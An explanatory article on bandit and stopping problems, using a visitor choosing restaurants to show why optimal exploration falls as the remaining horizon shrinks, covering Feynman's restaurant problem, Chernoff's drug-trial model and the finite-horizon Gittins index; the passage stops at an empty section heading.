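# How a shrinking time horizon lowers optimal exploration in bandit and stopping problems

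## What are bandit problems and stopping problems?

Bandit problems and stopping problems are two families of mathematical models for choosing under uncertainty. In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among the same options, learns about an option only by using it, and wants the largest total reward. In a stopping problem, options arrive one after another, and the person must decide when to stop looking and accept one. Statisticians developed much of the early theory with clinical trials and factory inspection in mind. Economists have since applied stopping problems to job search, and psychologists use both families to study how people weigh learning against immediate reward. When the number of choices is limited, researchers can also use the models to calculate how much it is still worth trying something new.

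Suppose a visitor spends seven nights in a city and eats out every night. Each night is a round, and the number of nights is the *horizon*. The *remaining horizon* is the number of nights left, including tonight. Each restaurant is an *arm*, named after the lever of a slot machine, or one-armed bandit. *Exploitation* means eating at the restaurant that looks best given what the visitor knows. *Exploration* means accepting a worse dinner tonight, on average, to learn about another restaurant. By this definition, a visitor who tries a new restaurant because it looks like the best one is exploiting. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, similarly defines exploration as taking the option with the lower expected reward now because its expected total, including future rewards, is higher.

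Suppose that every meal is either good or bad, and that each restaurant has its own fixed probability of serving a good one. The visitor's beliefs about that probability are called the *prior* before the first visit and the *posterior* after some visits. A common prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which makes the expected chance of a good meal 1/2. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes this choice as the conventional one. With this prior, the expected chance of a good meal after *s* good meals and *f* bad ones is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). A first meal therefore raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 if it is good and lowers it to 1/3 if it is bad.

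*Recall* is the ability to return to an option passed over earlier, as a diner usually can. The *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to choose differently after learning something. *Regret* is the reward lost by not playing the best arm in every round. The visitor's regret is the expected number of good meals from seven nights at the best restaurant, minus the expected number from the restaurants the visitor actually chooses. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, used a per-round version of this measure and described it as the loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs".

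### Working backwards from the last night

*Backward induction* solves a problem with a last round by finding the best choice in that round first, then in the round before it, and so on back to the present. A case with two nights left can be solved by hand. The visitor can return to an old favourite, where they estimate from long experience that the chance of a good meal is 55%, or try an untested place, where the expected chance is 50%.

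On the second and last night, there is no later meal to improve, so the visitor should go to the place with the higher estimate, whatever happened on the first night. If the visitor spends the first night at the favourite, they learn nothing new and return there on the second, for an average of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 good meals over the two nights.

If the visitor spends the first night at the untested place, that night is worth 0.50. The meal is good half the time, in which case the estimate rises to 2/3 and the visitor goes back. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3 and the visitor returns to the favourite, which is worth 0.55. The second night is then worth the average of 0.667 and 0.55, about 0.608, for a total of 1.108. Two nights at the favourite are worth 1.10, so the visitor should try the untested place first, even though it looks worse.

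Exploring is only slightly better than staying with the favourite. It lowers the chance of a good meal by 0.05 on the first night and raises it by 0.058 on the second (from 0.55 to 0.608). If the favourite's chance of a good meal were above 5/9, or about 55.6%, the visitor would do better to stay with it for both nights. The gain also depends entirely on recall, the option of returning to the favourite. If leaving the favourite meant losing the table for good, the visitor would have to eat at the new place on the second night whether the first meal was good or bad, so the information would have no value.

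The same procedure works for longer horizons, but the number of cases grows quickly. With two unknown arms and good-or-bad payoffs, the state consists of four counts, the successes and failures on each arm. After 100 rounds those counts can take 176,851 different combinations, and the calculation has to cover all of them before it steps back to round 99. No formula gives the best choice in every state, so people have to compute it. According to Jacko, Steck did this in 1964 for 25 rounds on a Univac 1105, and most later papers stopped at around 100 or 150. Many researchers concluded that exact solutions were infeasible for longer horizons. Jacko rightly calls this one of the field's myths, since his own program handled 4,440 rounds on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

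### Recall, noise and what counts as success

Formally, a stopping problem consists of a sequence of observations and a reward for stopping at each point in it. A solution is a *stopping rule*, which uses the observations so far to determine whether to stop or continue. For example, someone selling a house who receives one offer a day and pays for each further day of advertising needs a rule for when to accept. The rule is often a *threshold*, the quality above which one stops.

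Bandit and stopping problems both pose a choice between learning more and using what one already has, and backward induction can solve both when there is a last round. One difference is when the reward comes. In a bandit problem, every choice brings both a reward and information. In many search problems, as *Search as a simple take-the-best heuristic* points out, exploration comes before the reward, as when a hungry tourist walks the surrounding streets comparing restaurants before sitting down in one. The secretary problem, the best-known stopping problem, works this way. An interviewer sees candidates one at a time, can rank them only against each other, cannot call anyone back, and succeeds only by hiring the best one.

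The visitor's problem can fall between the two families, depending on how much one dinner reveals. In the late 1970s the physicist Richard Feynman worked on a version in which one visit reveals a restaurant's quality exactly and the diner knows in advance how quality varies across the city. He never published his analysis, but Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman’s restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, deciphered the surviving notes and proved the solution in them optimal. The best policy is to keep trying new places until one beats a threshold, which falls as the nights run out, and then to eat there every remaining night.

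| | Going back to an earlier option | What one observation reveals | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit problem | Possible | A payoff that is partly luck | Highest total reward |
| Secretary problem | Not possible | Rank among the options seen so far | Picking the single best option |
| Feynman's restaurant problem | Possible | The option's exact quality | Highest total reward |

The bandit problem and Feynman's version both count total reward, but noise makes the bandit problem much harder. One bad dinner may be bad luck, so a bandit player may need several visits to judge a restaurant, and may still give up on the best one. In Feynman's version, which has no noise, one visit is enough, and the player only has to decide when to stop searching. Christian and colleagues therefore regard it as an unusually clean setting for studying exploration.

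A noisy bandit problem with two arms can also turn into a stopping problem if one arm is already fully known. Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, analysed a doctor who has a standard drug with a known success rate, a new drug with an unknown one, and a fixed number of patients still to treat, which is the horizon. The doctor learns nothing from using the standard drug. If it was right to drop the new drug for one patient, it is still right for the next, because the evidence is the same and one fewer patient remains to benefit from any discovery. The doctor therefore switches at most once and only has to decide when, if ever, to drop the new drug. The visitor choosing between an old favourite and one untested restaurant faces the same problem.

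### How the bandit problem got its name and its schools

Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, first stated the problem in 1933. He argued that a researcher should use even meagre data to guide the choice of treatment, rather than wait for a large sample. He thought this mattered most where data accumulate slowly or where the individuals receiving the treatment are valuable. Robbins posed the problem again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work, as a game with two coins of unknown bias, a fixed number of tosses and a dollar for every head. One of his rules was to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, this loses at most 17.2 cents a toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents. Robbins thought all problems of this type share a dilemma, because a small preliminary sample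 gives the experimenter too little information and a large one leaves too few observations in which to use it.

A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits Robbins with creating this area of research, though on Jacko's account Thompson has the earlier claim. Neither used the terms "arms" or "bandits". The name "two-armed bandit" first appeared in a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, for a problem in which a player knows the success rates of two arms but not which arm has which. They then considered the case where the rates are also unknown, which is what the name now refers to. That problem already had a reputation for difficulty. The statistician Peter Whittle later recalled that it had so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

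Jacko sorts the later theory into three schools. Berry's, which dates from 1972, works mainly with a finite horizon. Gittins's began in 1974 and assumes an endless run in which each reward counts for a little less than the one before. Its main product is the Gittins index, a number calculated separately for each arm. Always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. Robbins's school grew out of a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. It also assumes an endless run, but it uses the average reward per round and puts eventually finding the better arm ahead of the rewards lost while searching. Only Berry's setting has a last round, so it best suits questions about a shrinking horizon. The horizon there determines how much learning is worth relative to earning, as the discount does in Gittins's setting.

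### Late in a run, or in a short run

The claim that a shorter horizon calls for less exploration can mean two things. It can mean that exploration should fall as a single run nears its end, so that someone staying a week should explore less on the sixth night than on the second. It can also mean that shorter runs call for less exploration from the start, so that someone staying three nights should be less willing to try an untested place on the first evening than someone staying fourteen.

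The example with the favourite and the untested restaurant shows how the two questions are related. With one night left, the untested place is worth trying only if the favourite's chance of a good meal is below 50%. The cut-off rises to 55.6% with two nights left and 59.1% with three. If the favourite serves a good meal 58% of the time, a visitor should try the untested place when arriving for three nights but not for two. Suppose the three-night visitor goes to the favourite on the first evening anyway. The visitor learns nothing new, so beliefs are unchanged with two nights left, and the best choice is now to stay with the favourite. The best choice depends only on beliefs and the remaining horizon, so this visitor is in the same position as someone who has just arrived for two nights. The two questions therefore have the same answer as long as beliefs stay the same.

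In practice the visitor's beliefs change from one night to the next, and exploration can fall during a run simply because there is less left to learn. Robbins gave a rule for a run with no end, which is to toss each coin at fixed times that become ever rarer and otherwise toss whichever coin has the better average so far. Under this rule the average loss per toss shrinks towards zero, and exploration keeps getting rarer even though there is no deadline. *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds* separates the effects of horizon and uncertainty, and finds that a longer horizon and greater uncertainty each strengthen the case for exploring.

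In Chernoff's drug trial, when 1% of the patients have been treated, the doctor should give up the new drug only if it looks at least 2.05 standard deviations worse than the old one. This threshold falls during the trial, to 0.56 at the halfway point and 0.20 when 90% have been treated. It falls both because fewer patients remain and because the estimate has become more precise.

Comparing trials of different sizes at the same amount of evidence isolates the effect of the horizon. Say the standard drug works about half the time and 100 patients have received the new one. If the horizon is 10,000 patients, the doctor should drop the new drug if its observed success rate trails by at least about 10 percentage points. If the horizon is a million, the gap should be at least about 18 points. The thresholds differ only because the larger trial has more patients still to treat. Averbeck made a similar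 comparison with two arms of unknown quality. He fixed the choices and outcomes of the first few rounds, varied the length of the run, and found that the untried arm's advantage in expected future reward was larger in longer runs.

Experiments on people need the same separation. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes the Horizon Task, designed by Wilson and colleagues, in which participants play a series of two-option games that allow either one choice or six. Players can't use anything they learn from the choice in a one-choice game later, so these games give a baseline for each player's preference for the unfamiliar. If the same player chooses the lesser-known option more often at the start of a six-choice game, the length of the game is the likely reason. A fall in exploration during one long game would be much harder to interpret, because the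 player also knows more by the end.

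## Why is a discovery worth less when fewer rounds remain?

Exploration loses value as the horizon shrinks mainly because there are fewer chances to use what was learned. A visitor who finds an excellent restaurant on the second of seven nights can go back five times, while one who finds it on the sixth night can go back once, and on the seventh night not at all. Trying somewhere new means giving up the same amount on any of these nights, namely the difference in quality between dinner at the current favourite and an average dinner at an unknown place. But each passing night leaves fewer later dinners for a good find to improve.

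*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong et al., 2026) gives the example of a traveller in a new city. If the stay lasts several months, a newly discovered dish can become a regular order, but if the traveller leaves tomorrow it can't. Brian Christian gives an example from his own life in *Solving Feynman's Formula for Eating Well* (Nautilus). He lived in San Francisco and his fiancée in Oakland, and they planned to settle in Oakland, so they resolved to visit only their favourite places in San Francisco and try new ones in Oakland. When they chose San Francisco instead, they reversed the rule because the time they had left in each city had changed, although they knew no more about either one than before.

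Feynman's restaurant problem makes the argument exact. It began with his friend and biographer Ralph Leighton, who kept ordering the ginger chicken at a Thai restaurant in Glendale, California, and wondered how often to try something else. Christian and colleagues place the conversation at that restaurant in the late 1970s, but according to *Richard Feynman and the Math of Menu Choices* (Bruce, 2026), Leighton now believes he raised the question in the early 1980s at Feynman's beach house in Mexico. Leighton says he never defined the question clearly, and that Feynman picked a version he could solve. Feynman's notes were hard to decipher partly because he was defining the problem while solving it. Griffiths worked out what they meant in 2013, and the full proof followed in 2026.

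### The threshold when qualities are evenly spread

Feynman assumed that a restaurant's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that one dinner reveals it exactly. The visitor can always go back to an earlier restaurant or try a new one.

If *n* nights remain, including tonight, and the best restaurant so far has quality *b*, eating there every night gives a total quality of *nb*.

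The alternative is to try one new restaurant tonight and spend the other *n* − 1 nights at the better of the two. Tonight's dinner is then worth 1/2 on average. With probability *b*, the new place is worse than the favourite and the visitor goes back. With probability 1 − *b*, it is better, and its quality averages (1 + *b*)/2, halfway between *b* and 1. Each later night is therefore worth *b*² + (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)/2, which simplifies to (1 + *b*²)/2. The whole plan is worth

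1/2 + (*n* − 1)(1 + *b*²)/2.

The threshold is the value of *b* at which the two plans are equally good. Setting the totals equal and collecting terms gives *b*² = *n*(1 − *b*)². Taking square roots gives *b* = √*n* × (1 − *b*), and so

*b* = √*n*/(√*n* + 1).

This is the formula in Feynman's notes. In *Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task* (2020), Sang, Todd and colleagues used backward induction to solve a card-game version with a limited set of possible values. Christian and colleagues proved that this solution matches Feynman's when the values become continuous.

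When both sides of *b*² = *n*(1 − *b*)² are halved, the left side, *b*²/2, is the average loss from the chance that the new place is worse, which the visitor suffers only once because they don't go back. The right side, *n*(1 − *b*)²/2, is the average gain from the chance that the new place is better, summed over all *n* nights, including tonight, so only the gain depends on how many nights are left.

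| Nights left | Threshold | Share of restaurants good enough to settle for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 9% |

The threshold falls slowly at first and quickly near the end. It drops by 0.11 as the number of nights left falls from 100 to 16, and by 0.17 between four nights left and the last night. In an experiment by Christian and colleagues, people who played this game also lowered their thresholds, but at a roughly constant rate.

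Suppose a visitor's favourite place has a quality of 0.70. A new place has a 30% chance of being better, by 0.15 on average, so trying one adds 0.045 to the expected quality of each later night. It also lowers tonight's expected quality by 0.20. Over five later nights the total gain is 0.225, which exceeds that loss, but over four it is only 0.18. The visitor should therefore try somewhere new when six nights are left, including tonight, and stay with the favourite when five are left.

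Suppose they try somewhere new with six nights left, and it turns out to be a 0.40. The next evening they should return to the 0.70 restaurant and stay with it, although one night earlier it wasn't good enough to settle for. They already knew how quality varies across the city, so the bad dinner didn't change their beliefs about untried restaurants. As long as their favourite stays the same, only the shrinking horizon can make them stop exploring, unlike in a noisy bandit problem.

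### Why looking one night ahead is enough

The derivation compares settling now with trying exactly one more restaurant. The visitor could also follow other plans, such as trying three more, or eating at the favourite tonight and exploring tomorrow. The formula is right only if considering them would not change the decision.

In *Feynman's restaurant problem*, Gottlieb argues that putting off exploration never helps in a related puzzle, which he invented in 2004 from Leighton's story. If a plan mixes new dishes with repeats of the best so far, the diner can move all the new dishes to the front without doing worse on average. The new dishes have the same average value whenever the diner orders them, and the repeats are at least as good as before because they now follow more tries. A diner who goes back to the favourite should therefore keep ordering it, so the only decision is when to stop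 trying new dishes.

A general theorem in Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* covers the remaining case, plans with several more tries. It concerns the one-stage look-ahead rule, which is to stop as soon as stopping now is worth at least as much as continuing for one stage and then stopping. Ferguson calls a problem monotone if, once this condition holds, it will hold at every later stage, whatever happens in between. He proves that the rule is optimal in every monotone problem with a last round.

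Feynman's problem is monotone, meaning that once the favourite is above the threshold, it stays above. The threshold falls each night, and the best place so far can't get worse because the visitor can always return to it. So if the favourite is above tonight's threshold, a visitor who tried one more place tonight would want to settle tomorrow, whatever they found, and the option of searching longer adds nothing to the value of that try. If the favourite is below the threshold, one more try already beats settling, so the visitor should continue whether or not a longer search would be even better.

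Looking only one step ahead can fail when a problem isn't monotone. In Ferguson's example, the reward for stopping is 1 now, 0 after one stage, 2 after two stages and 0 after that. The one-stage rule stops immediately because 1 is greater than 0, so it misses the reward of 2.

Noise can cause the same kind of failure in a bandit problem. Suppose the favourite serves a good meal 55% of the time, and another restaurant has served one good meal and two bad ones. With the usual even prior, the expected chance of a good meal there is 2/5. One more good meal would raise it only to 1/2, so no single visit could change where the visitor eats next. A rule that looks one visit ahead therefore gives the information no value, however long the stay. But two more good meals would raise the estimate to 4/7, about 57%, so the restaurant is worth another try if the stay is long enough. The bandit version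 of this method, the knowledge gradient, treats the current choice as the last opportunity to learn. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) describes it as a heuristic, whereas in Feynman's problem the same reasoning gives the exact optimum.

### What happens on the last night

On the last night, the visitor only has to compare the favourite with an average untried restaurant, so the threshold is the mean quality, whatever the spread. If the best restaurant so far is a 0.40, the visitor should try somewhere new even on the last night. On a seven-night stay, that happens only if the first six restaurants all fall below 0.50, which has a chance of 1 in 64. Christian told Nautilus that someone eating at a place for the last time should order their favourite, which is nearly always right.

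Christian and colleagues count every visit to a new restaurant as exploring. Strictly, leaving a 0.40 restaurant for an unknown one is exploitation, because the unknown one looks better. Trying a new restaurant is exploration only when the favourite lies between the mean and the threshold. That range is 0.50 to 0.91 with 100 nights left and 0.50 to 0.67 with four left, and it is empty on the last night.

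A visitor who ignores the value of information loses very little on a short stay but much more on a long one. Suppose a visitor never explores in the strict sense, but leaves restaurants that are below average and settles on the first one above it. Over seven nights, they collect 4.75 points on average, while the optimal thresholds yield 4.91, about 3% more. Over 100 nights, they collect 74.5 points, while the optimal thresholds yield more than 90, a gain of over 20%.

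### How the spread of qualities matters

For any distribution of quality, the visitor should try somewhere new if the expected loss in quality tonight, *b* minus the mean, is less than *n* − 1 times the expected improvement on each later night. That improvement depends on how much better than the favourite the best untried places might be. Christian and colleagues derived thresholds for three cities besides Feynman's. In the triangular case, good restaurants are common but quality has a ceiling. In the exponential case, quality has no ceiling but excellent restaurants quickly become rare. In the power-law case, a few restaurants are far better than all the others.

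Under the power law, qualities start at 1 and average 2, and a new restaurant beats *b* with probability 1/*b*². Trying one therefore brings an expected improvement of 1/*b* on each later night. At the threshold, the expected loss tonight, *b* − 2, equals the expected gain over the later nights, (*n* − 1)/*b*, which gives *b* = 1 + √*n*. The share of restaurants above this threshold is 1/(1 + √*n*)², the square of the share in the even case.

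| Spread of qualities | Good enough on the last night | Good enough with 4 nights left | Good enough with 20 nights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Top 56% | Top 38% | Top 21% |
| Even | Top 50% | Top 33% | Top 18% |
| Exponential | Top 37% | Top 20% | Top 8% |
| Power law | Top 25% | Top 11% | Top 3% |

With 20 nights left, a visitor to the power-law city should hold out for the top 3% of restaurants, while a visitor to Feynman's city can settle for the top 18%. The threshold also falls by very different amounts as the deadline approaches. If the average score is 50 in all four cities, the threshold falls over those 20 nights to 50 from 67 in the triangular city, 82 in the even one, 126 in the exponential one and 137 in the power-law one. If every restaurant were equally good, the threshold would always be 50 and the horizon wouldn't matter. Two people with the same deadline can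 therefore reasonably disagree about how much to explore if they disagree about how good the best untried option might be.

### What the argument assumes

The visitor in Feynman's problem knows when the stay will end. If the stay had the same chance of ending after every night, the threshold would stay constant. The visitor also knows from the start how restaurant quality varies across the city. Someone who didn't know this would learn about the city's restaurants from each dinner, and might lower their standards after a few bad ones even with plenty of time left.

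The threshold is only slightly lower when a visitor can stay at a new restaurant they like but can never return to one they have left. With four nights left, it is 0.64 instead of 0.67. Trying somewhere new is riskier, so the visitor settles a little sooner, but the threshold still falls as the nights run out.

Feedback in Feynman's problem is exact and immediate. In Gottlieb's puzzle, the visitor learns only whether a new dish is the best so far. A blog post, *Feynman's Restaurant Problem* (2022), works through the solution, which is to try about √(2(*D* + 1)) − 1 restaurants on a stay of *D* nights and then keep returning to the best of them. On a seven-night stay, the visitor tries three places and spends the other four nights at the best one. The number is fixed in advance because a visitor who can't see scores can't tell an outstanding restaurant from one that only beat two poor ones.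 This plan averages 4.5 points on Feynman's scale, compared with 4.91 when scores are visible. The number of places worth trying still grows roughly as the square root of the length of the stay, so the main argument doesn't need exact scores. Delayed feedback reduces the value of a discovery more directly, because the visitor can't use the result while waiting for it.

Finally, every dinner counts towards the total, and the favourite is as enjoyable on the tenth visit as on the first. If only the final choice counted, neither a bad earlier dinner nor the number of times the visitor could reuse a discovery would matter. As Christian acknowledged to Nautilus, most people would tire of ginger chicken every day for a month, and the formula leaves out the pleasure of novelty. A diner who enjoys variety for its own sake may still have a reason to order something new at the last meal, when learning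 no longer helps.

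## How does the Gittins index change with a finite horizon?

Looking only one night ahead solves Feynman's problem, but it can fail when the quality of each dinner is partly random. The Gittins index handles this case by giving each arm a number that reflects both how good the arm looks and how much the player could gain by learning more about it. When play has a fixed end, an arm's index falls towards the arm's expected payoff as the rounds run out, even if the player has learned nothing new about the arm.

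### One unknown arm and one known payoff

The index comes from the one-armed bandit problem, which Lattimore and Szepesvári define in *Bandit Algorithms* as a two-armed bandit in which one arm pays a fixed, known amount. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved it for a finite horizon in 1956. Lattimore (2015) summarises their solution in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*: the player should choose the unknown arm as long as its index is above the known payoff, then switch to the known arm for good. The index depends only on the player's beliefs about the unknown arm and the number of rounds left.

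The index is the known payoff at which the player is indifferent between taking that payoff in every remaining round and playing the unknown arm now, with the right to switch to the known payoff later. In the example of the visitor choosing between an old favourite and an untested restaurant, the untested restaurant's index is the cut-off: 50% with one night left, 55.6% with two and 59.1% with three.

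The index can also be read as a price. Suppose there is no favourite, a good meal is worth 1, and the untested restaurant charges a fee for each visit, which the visitor can stop making at any time. The index is the highest fee per visit worth paying, because paying a fee has the same effect on the total as giving up a known payoff of that size. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) similarly describes the finite-horizon index as the price worth paying to play an arm at most a given number of times.

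A visitor who had to commit to every visit in advance would pay no more than the expected payoff. A visitor who can stop at any time would pay more, because they can leave after a bad start and keep going after a good one. The *exploration bonus* is the amount by which the index exceeds the expected payoff. Adding rounds never lowers this bonus, since a visitor with four nights left can always follow the best plan for three. In the one-armed bandit, a shorter horizon therefore never makes the unknown arm more attractive if beliefs stay the same.

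### Working out the index by hand

The untested restaurant's chance of serving a good meal is at first equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and *λ* is the fee. With one night left, the visitor has a 1/2 chance of a good meal there, so the index is 1/2.

With two nights left, the first dinner brings an expected profit of 1/2 − *λ*. The visitor goes back only if it is good, which happens half the time and raises the estimate to 2/3. The whole plan is worth

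(1/2 − *λ*) + 1/2 × (2/3 − *λ*) = 5/6 − 3*λ*/2.

This is zero when *λ* = 5/9, or about 0.556.

With three nights left, the best plan is still to stop after the first bad meal. The visitor reaches the third dinner only if the first two are good, which has a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and by then the estimate is 3/4. The plan is worth

(1/2 − *λ*) + 1/2 × (2/3 − *λ*) + 1/3 × (3/4 − *λ*) = 13/12 − 11*λ*/6,

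which is zero when *λ* = 13/22, or about 0.591. Stopping after a bad first meal is right at this fee, because a restaurant with one bad meal and two nights left has an index of only 3/8.

With four nights left, the same reasoning adds a term of 1/4 × (4/5 − *λ*), and the index rises to 77/125, or 0.616. With five or more nights left, the plan is less simple, because a visitor whose first three meals were good should return after a bad fourth one. The estimate of 2/3 is still above the fee.

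Each of these fractions is also the plan's expected number of good meals divided by its expected number of visits. With three nights left, the plan produces an average of 13/12 good meals in an average of 11/6 visits, which gives 13/22. *Computing a Classic Index for Finite-Horizon Bandits* defines the index as the highest ratio of expected reward to expected time that any stopping rule can achieve before the deadline.

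For longer horizons, a computer can find the index by calibration. It solves the one-armed bandit by backward induction for many values of the known payoff and looks for the value at which the two plans are equally good. According to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), this has long been the preferred method.

The same calculation shows how evidence affects the index. All three restaurants below have an expected payoff of 0.5.

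| Meals so far | 1 night left | 2 nights left | 3 nights left | 4 nights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.591 | 0.616 |
| 1 good, 1 bad | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| 9 good, 9 bad | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.518 |

The restaurant the visitor knows least about has the largest bonus, and its bonus also shrinks most as the deadline approaches. The untested restaurant's index is higher than that of the restaurant with 18 past meals by 0.098 with four nights left, by 0.048 with two nights left, and by zero on the last night.

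Noise also reduces the bonus. If one dinner revealed the untested restaurant's quality exactly, the restaurant's index would equal Feynman's threshold, which is 0.586 with two nights left and 0.667 with four. When luck partly determines how good a dinner is, the visitor learns less from each one, and the index falls to 0.556 with two nights left and 0.616 with four.

### Gittins's theorem for endless play

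The one-armed bandit has only one unknown arm. Gittins's theorem extends the index to any number of unknown arms, provided that play never ends and the player discounts rewards geometrically, so that a reward in round *t* counts for *γ*^(*t* − 1) of its value, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. This discounting has the same effect as a constant chance of 1 − *γ* that play ends after each round. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, defines an arm's index as the largest tax per play at which it is still worth starting to play the arm, given the right to retire later. Under these conditions, always playing the arm with the highest index maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

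This greatly simplifies the problem because the player can work out each arm's index without looking at the others. With ten arms that either succeed or fail on each pull, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations of the 20 success and failure counts after 100 rounds, far too many to list. The two counts for a single arm have only 5,151 possible combinations. If an eleventh arm appears, the player calculates its index and the other ten don't change.

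Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, gave an intuitive proof that always playing the arm with the highest index maximizes average earnings. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose an owner charges a fee for each play and sets each arm's fee equal to its index. The owner lowers the fee to match if bad results push the index below it, but never raises it after good results. On these terms, no strategy can earn more on average than it pays in fees, and a player who always chooses the arm with the highest index breaks even. This player also pays the highest fees first, when discounting reduces them least. No other order of play leads to a larger total of fees, so none can earn more on average.

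### Why the theorem fails when play has a fixed end

The proof relies on an arm's fees being the same no matter when the player plays it, which is true in endless play with geometric discounting. If the player leaves an arm alone for ten rounds, beliefs about it are unchanged and the future is as long as before, so its index stays the same. With a fixed end, ten fewer rounds remain in which to use anything learned from the arm, so its index falls even though the player hasn't played it. Jacko explains that this makes the problem "restless", the term for bandits in which arms change even when nobody plays them. Lattimore notes that Berry and Fristedt had shown by 1985 that the index rule is optimal in general only under geometric discounting.

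This difficulty does not arise in the one-armed bandit. Pulling the known arm gives no new information, so its index equals its payoff however many rounds are left. Only the unknown arm's index falls, and the player accounts for that by comparing the two indices again in each round.

When both arms are unknown, the index rule can fail with as few as two rounds left. Suppose the visitor has eaten at the favourite 18 times, and 10 of the meals were good. Starting from the even prior, the expected chance of a good meal there is 11/20, or 55%. Its two-night index is slightly higher, 0.558, because some uncertainty remains. The untested restaurant's index is 0.556, so the rule sends the visitor to the favourite first. Starting there gives an expected 1.10 good meals over the two nights, while starting at the untested restaurant gives 1.108, as in the earlier example.

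The error comes from the favourite's small bonus. The index includes it because a visitor with a known alternative worth 0.558 a night would switch to that alternative after a bad dinner. This visitor has no such alternative, only an untested restaurant estimated at 50%. A bad dinner would lower the favourite's estimate to 52.4%, so the visitor would still go back. The information from the dinner is worth nothing because it can't change any decision.

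Lattimore gives a similar counterexample with normally distributed payoffs and two rounds remaining. One arm has an expected payoff of 0, and the player's uncertainty about it has a variance of 1. The other arm is better known, with a variance of 1/2. The index rule picks the better-known arm when its expected payoff is above 0.082, but the best strategy picks it only above 0.116. Between these values the index rule explores too little, which lowers the expected total payoff over the two rounds by at most about 0.035. By comparison, luck alone typically moves each payoff by about 1.

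According to Lattimore, a 2012 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues asserted without proof that the finite-horizon Gittins rule was optimal. In a 2016 paper, Kaufmann states that it is not optimal and treats it as a good approximation.

### How close the index rule comes to the optimum

Kaufmann tested the approximation on two arms with binary rewards and uniform priors, where a computer can find the optimal strategy. Averaged over a million simulated games, the index rule's regret was very close to the optimal strategy's at every horizon up to 70 rounds. Kaufmann also cites Ginebra and Clayton, who found similar results in 1999 for several priors and short horizons. Lattimore compared the two strategies over 2,000 rounds on two arms with normally distributed rewards and found their behaviour almost indistinguishable.

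All these comparisons use two arms, because the exact optimum soon becomes too hard to compute with more. Lattimore proves a weaker result for larger numbers of arms. If the arms are normally distributed and the player starts with no opinion about them, the index rule's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the horizon, and no strategy that does reasonably well on every set of arms can improve on that rate. The proof doesn't specify the constant multiplying the logarithm, so it doesn't show how much the rule loses in a given problem. This evidence is good enough to use the finite-horizon index as a guide to how exploration should change near a deadline, but it doesn't guarantee that each choice is right.

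Some clinical trial designers use Gittins's original, discounted index for trials with a fixed number of patients, choosing the discount factor to suit the trial's size. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) leaves the finite-horizon version out of its comparisons because the two performed almost identically in most trials and the original takes less computing. However, Jacko's survey reports that the discounted version tends to produce less learning than the optimal design, and that calculations for binary outcomes confirm that the finite-horizon version is more accurate. A suitable discount factor can match a trial's length on average, but it stays the same for every patient, so the index can't fall just because few patients remain.

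### Slow at first and fast at the end

For normally distributed payoffs, Lattimore worked out how the exploration bonus depends on the number of rounds left. Suppose each payoff equals the arm's true average plus noise with a variance of 1, and the player's beliefs about that average have a variance of *σ*². The bonus then doesn't depend on how good the arm looks. When the number of remaining rounds, *m*, is large, it is close to

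√(2*σ*² log(*m*/(log *m*)^1.5)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Lattimore proved this by finding upper and lower bounds on the quantity inside the outer logarithm and showing that they agree, up to a constant factor, as *m* grows.

A rough argument explains the shape of the formula. Suppose the fee is *b* above the arm's expected payoff. Paying it makes sense only because the arm's true average might exceed the fee. For a bell curve, the chance of that shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*b*²/2*σ*²). If the average does exceed the fee, the player can profit in nearly all of the *m* rounds. The gamble breaks even roughly when *m* times this chance is 1, which makes *b* about √(2*σ*² log *m*). The term (log *m*)^1.5 corrects for smaller factors the argument ignores, such as the size of the profit and the cost of testing.

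Because the bonus depends on the square root of a logarithm, lengthening an already long horizon justifies only slightly more exploration. Lattimore also gives a practical approximation that multiplies the quantity inside the outer logarithm by 1/4, a constant chosen to fit the computed values. When *σ*² is 1, the approximate bonus is about 3.0 with 10,000 rounds left, 2.3 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 100. The exact value is 0.195 with two rounds left and zero with one. The bonus therefore falls by about 0.7 over the first 9,000 rounds and by about 1.4 over the last 100.

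These figures hold the player's beliefs fixed, so they describe an arm that the player does not play. Playing the arm reduces *σ*² and shrinks the bonus much faster than the approaching deadline does. If the player starts with no opinion, *σ*² is 1/10 after ten plays. Early in a long run, then, an arm's bonus falls mostly because the player learns about it, and the deadline has little effect until it is fairly close.

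### Rules that ignore the deadline

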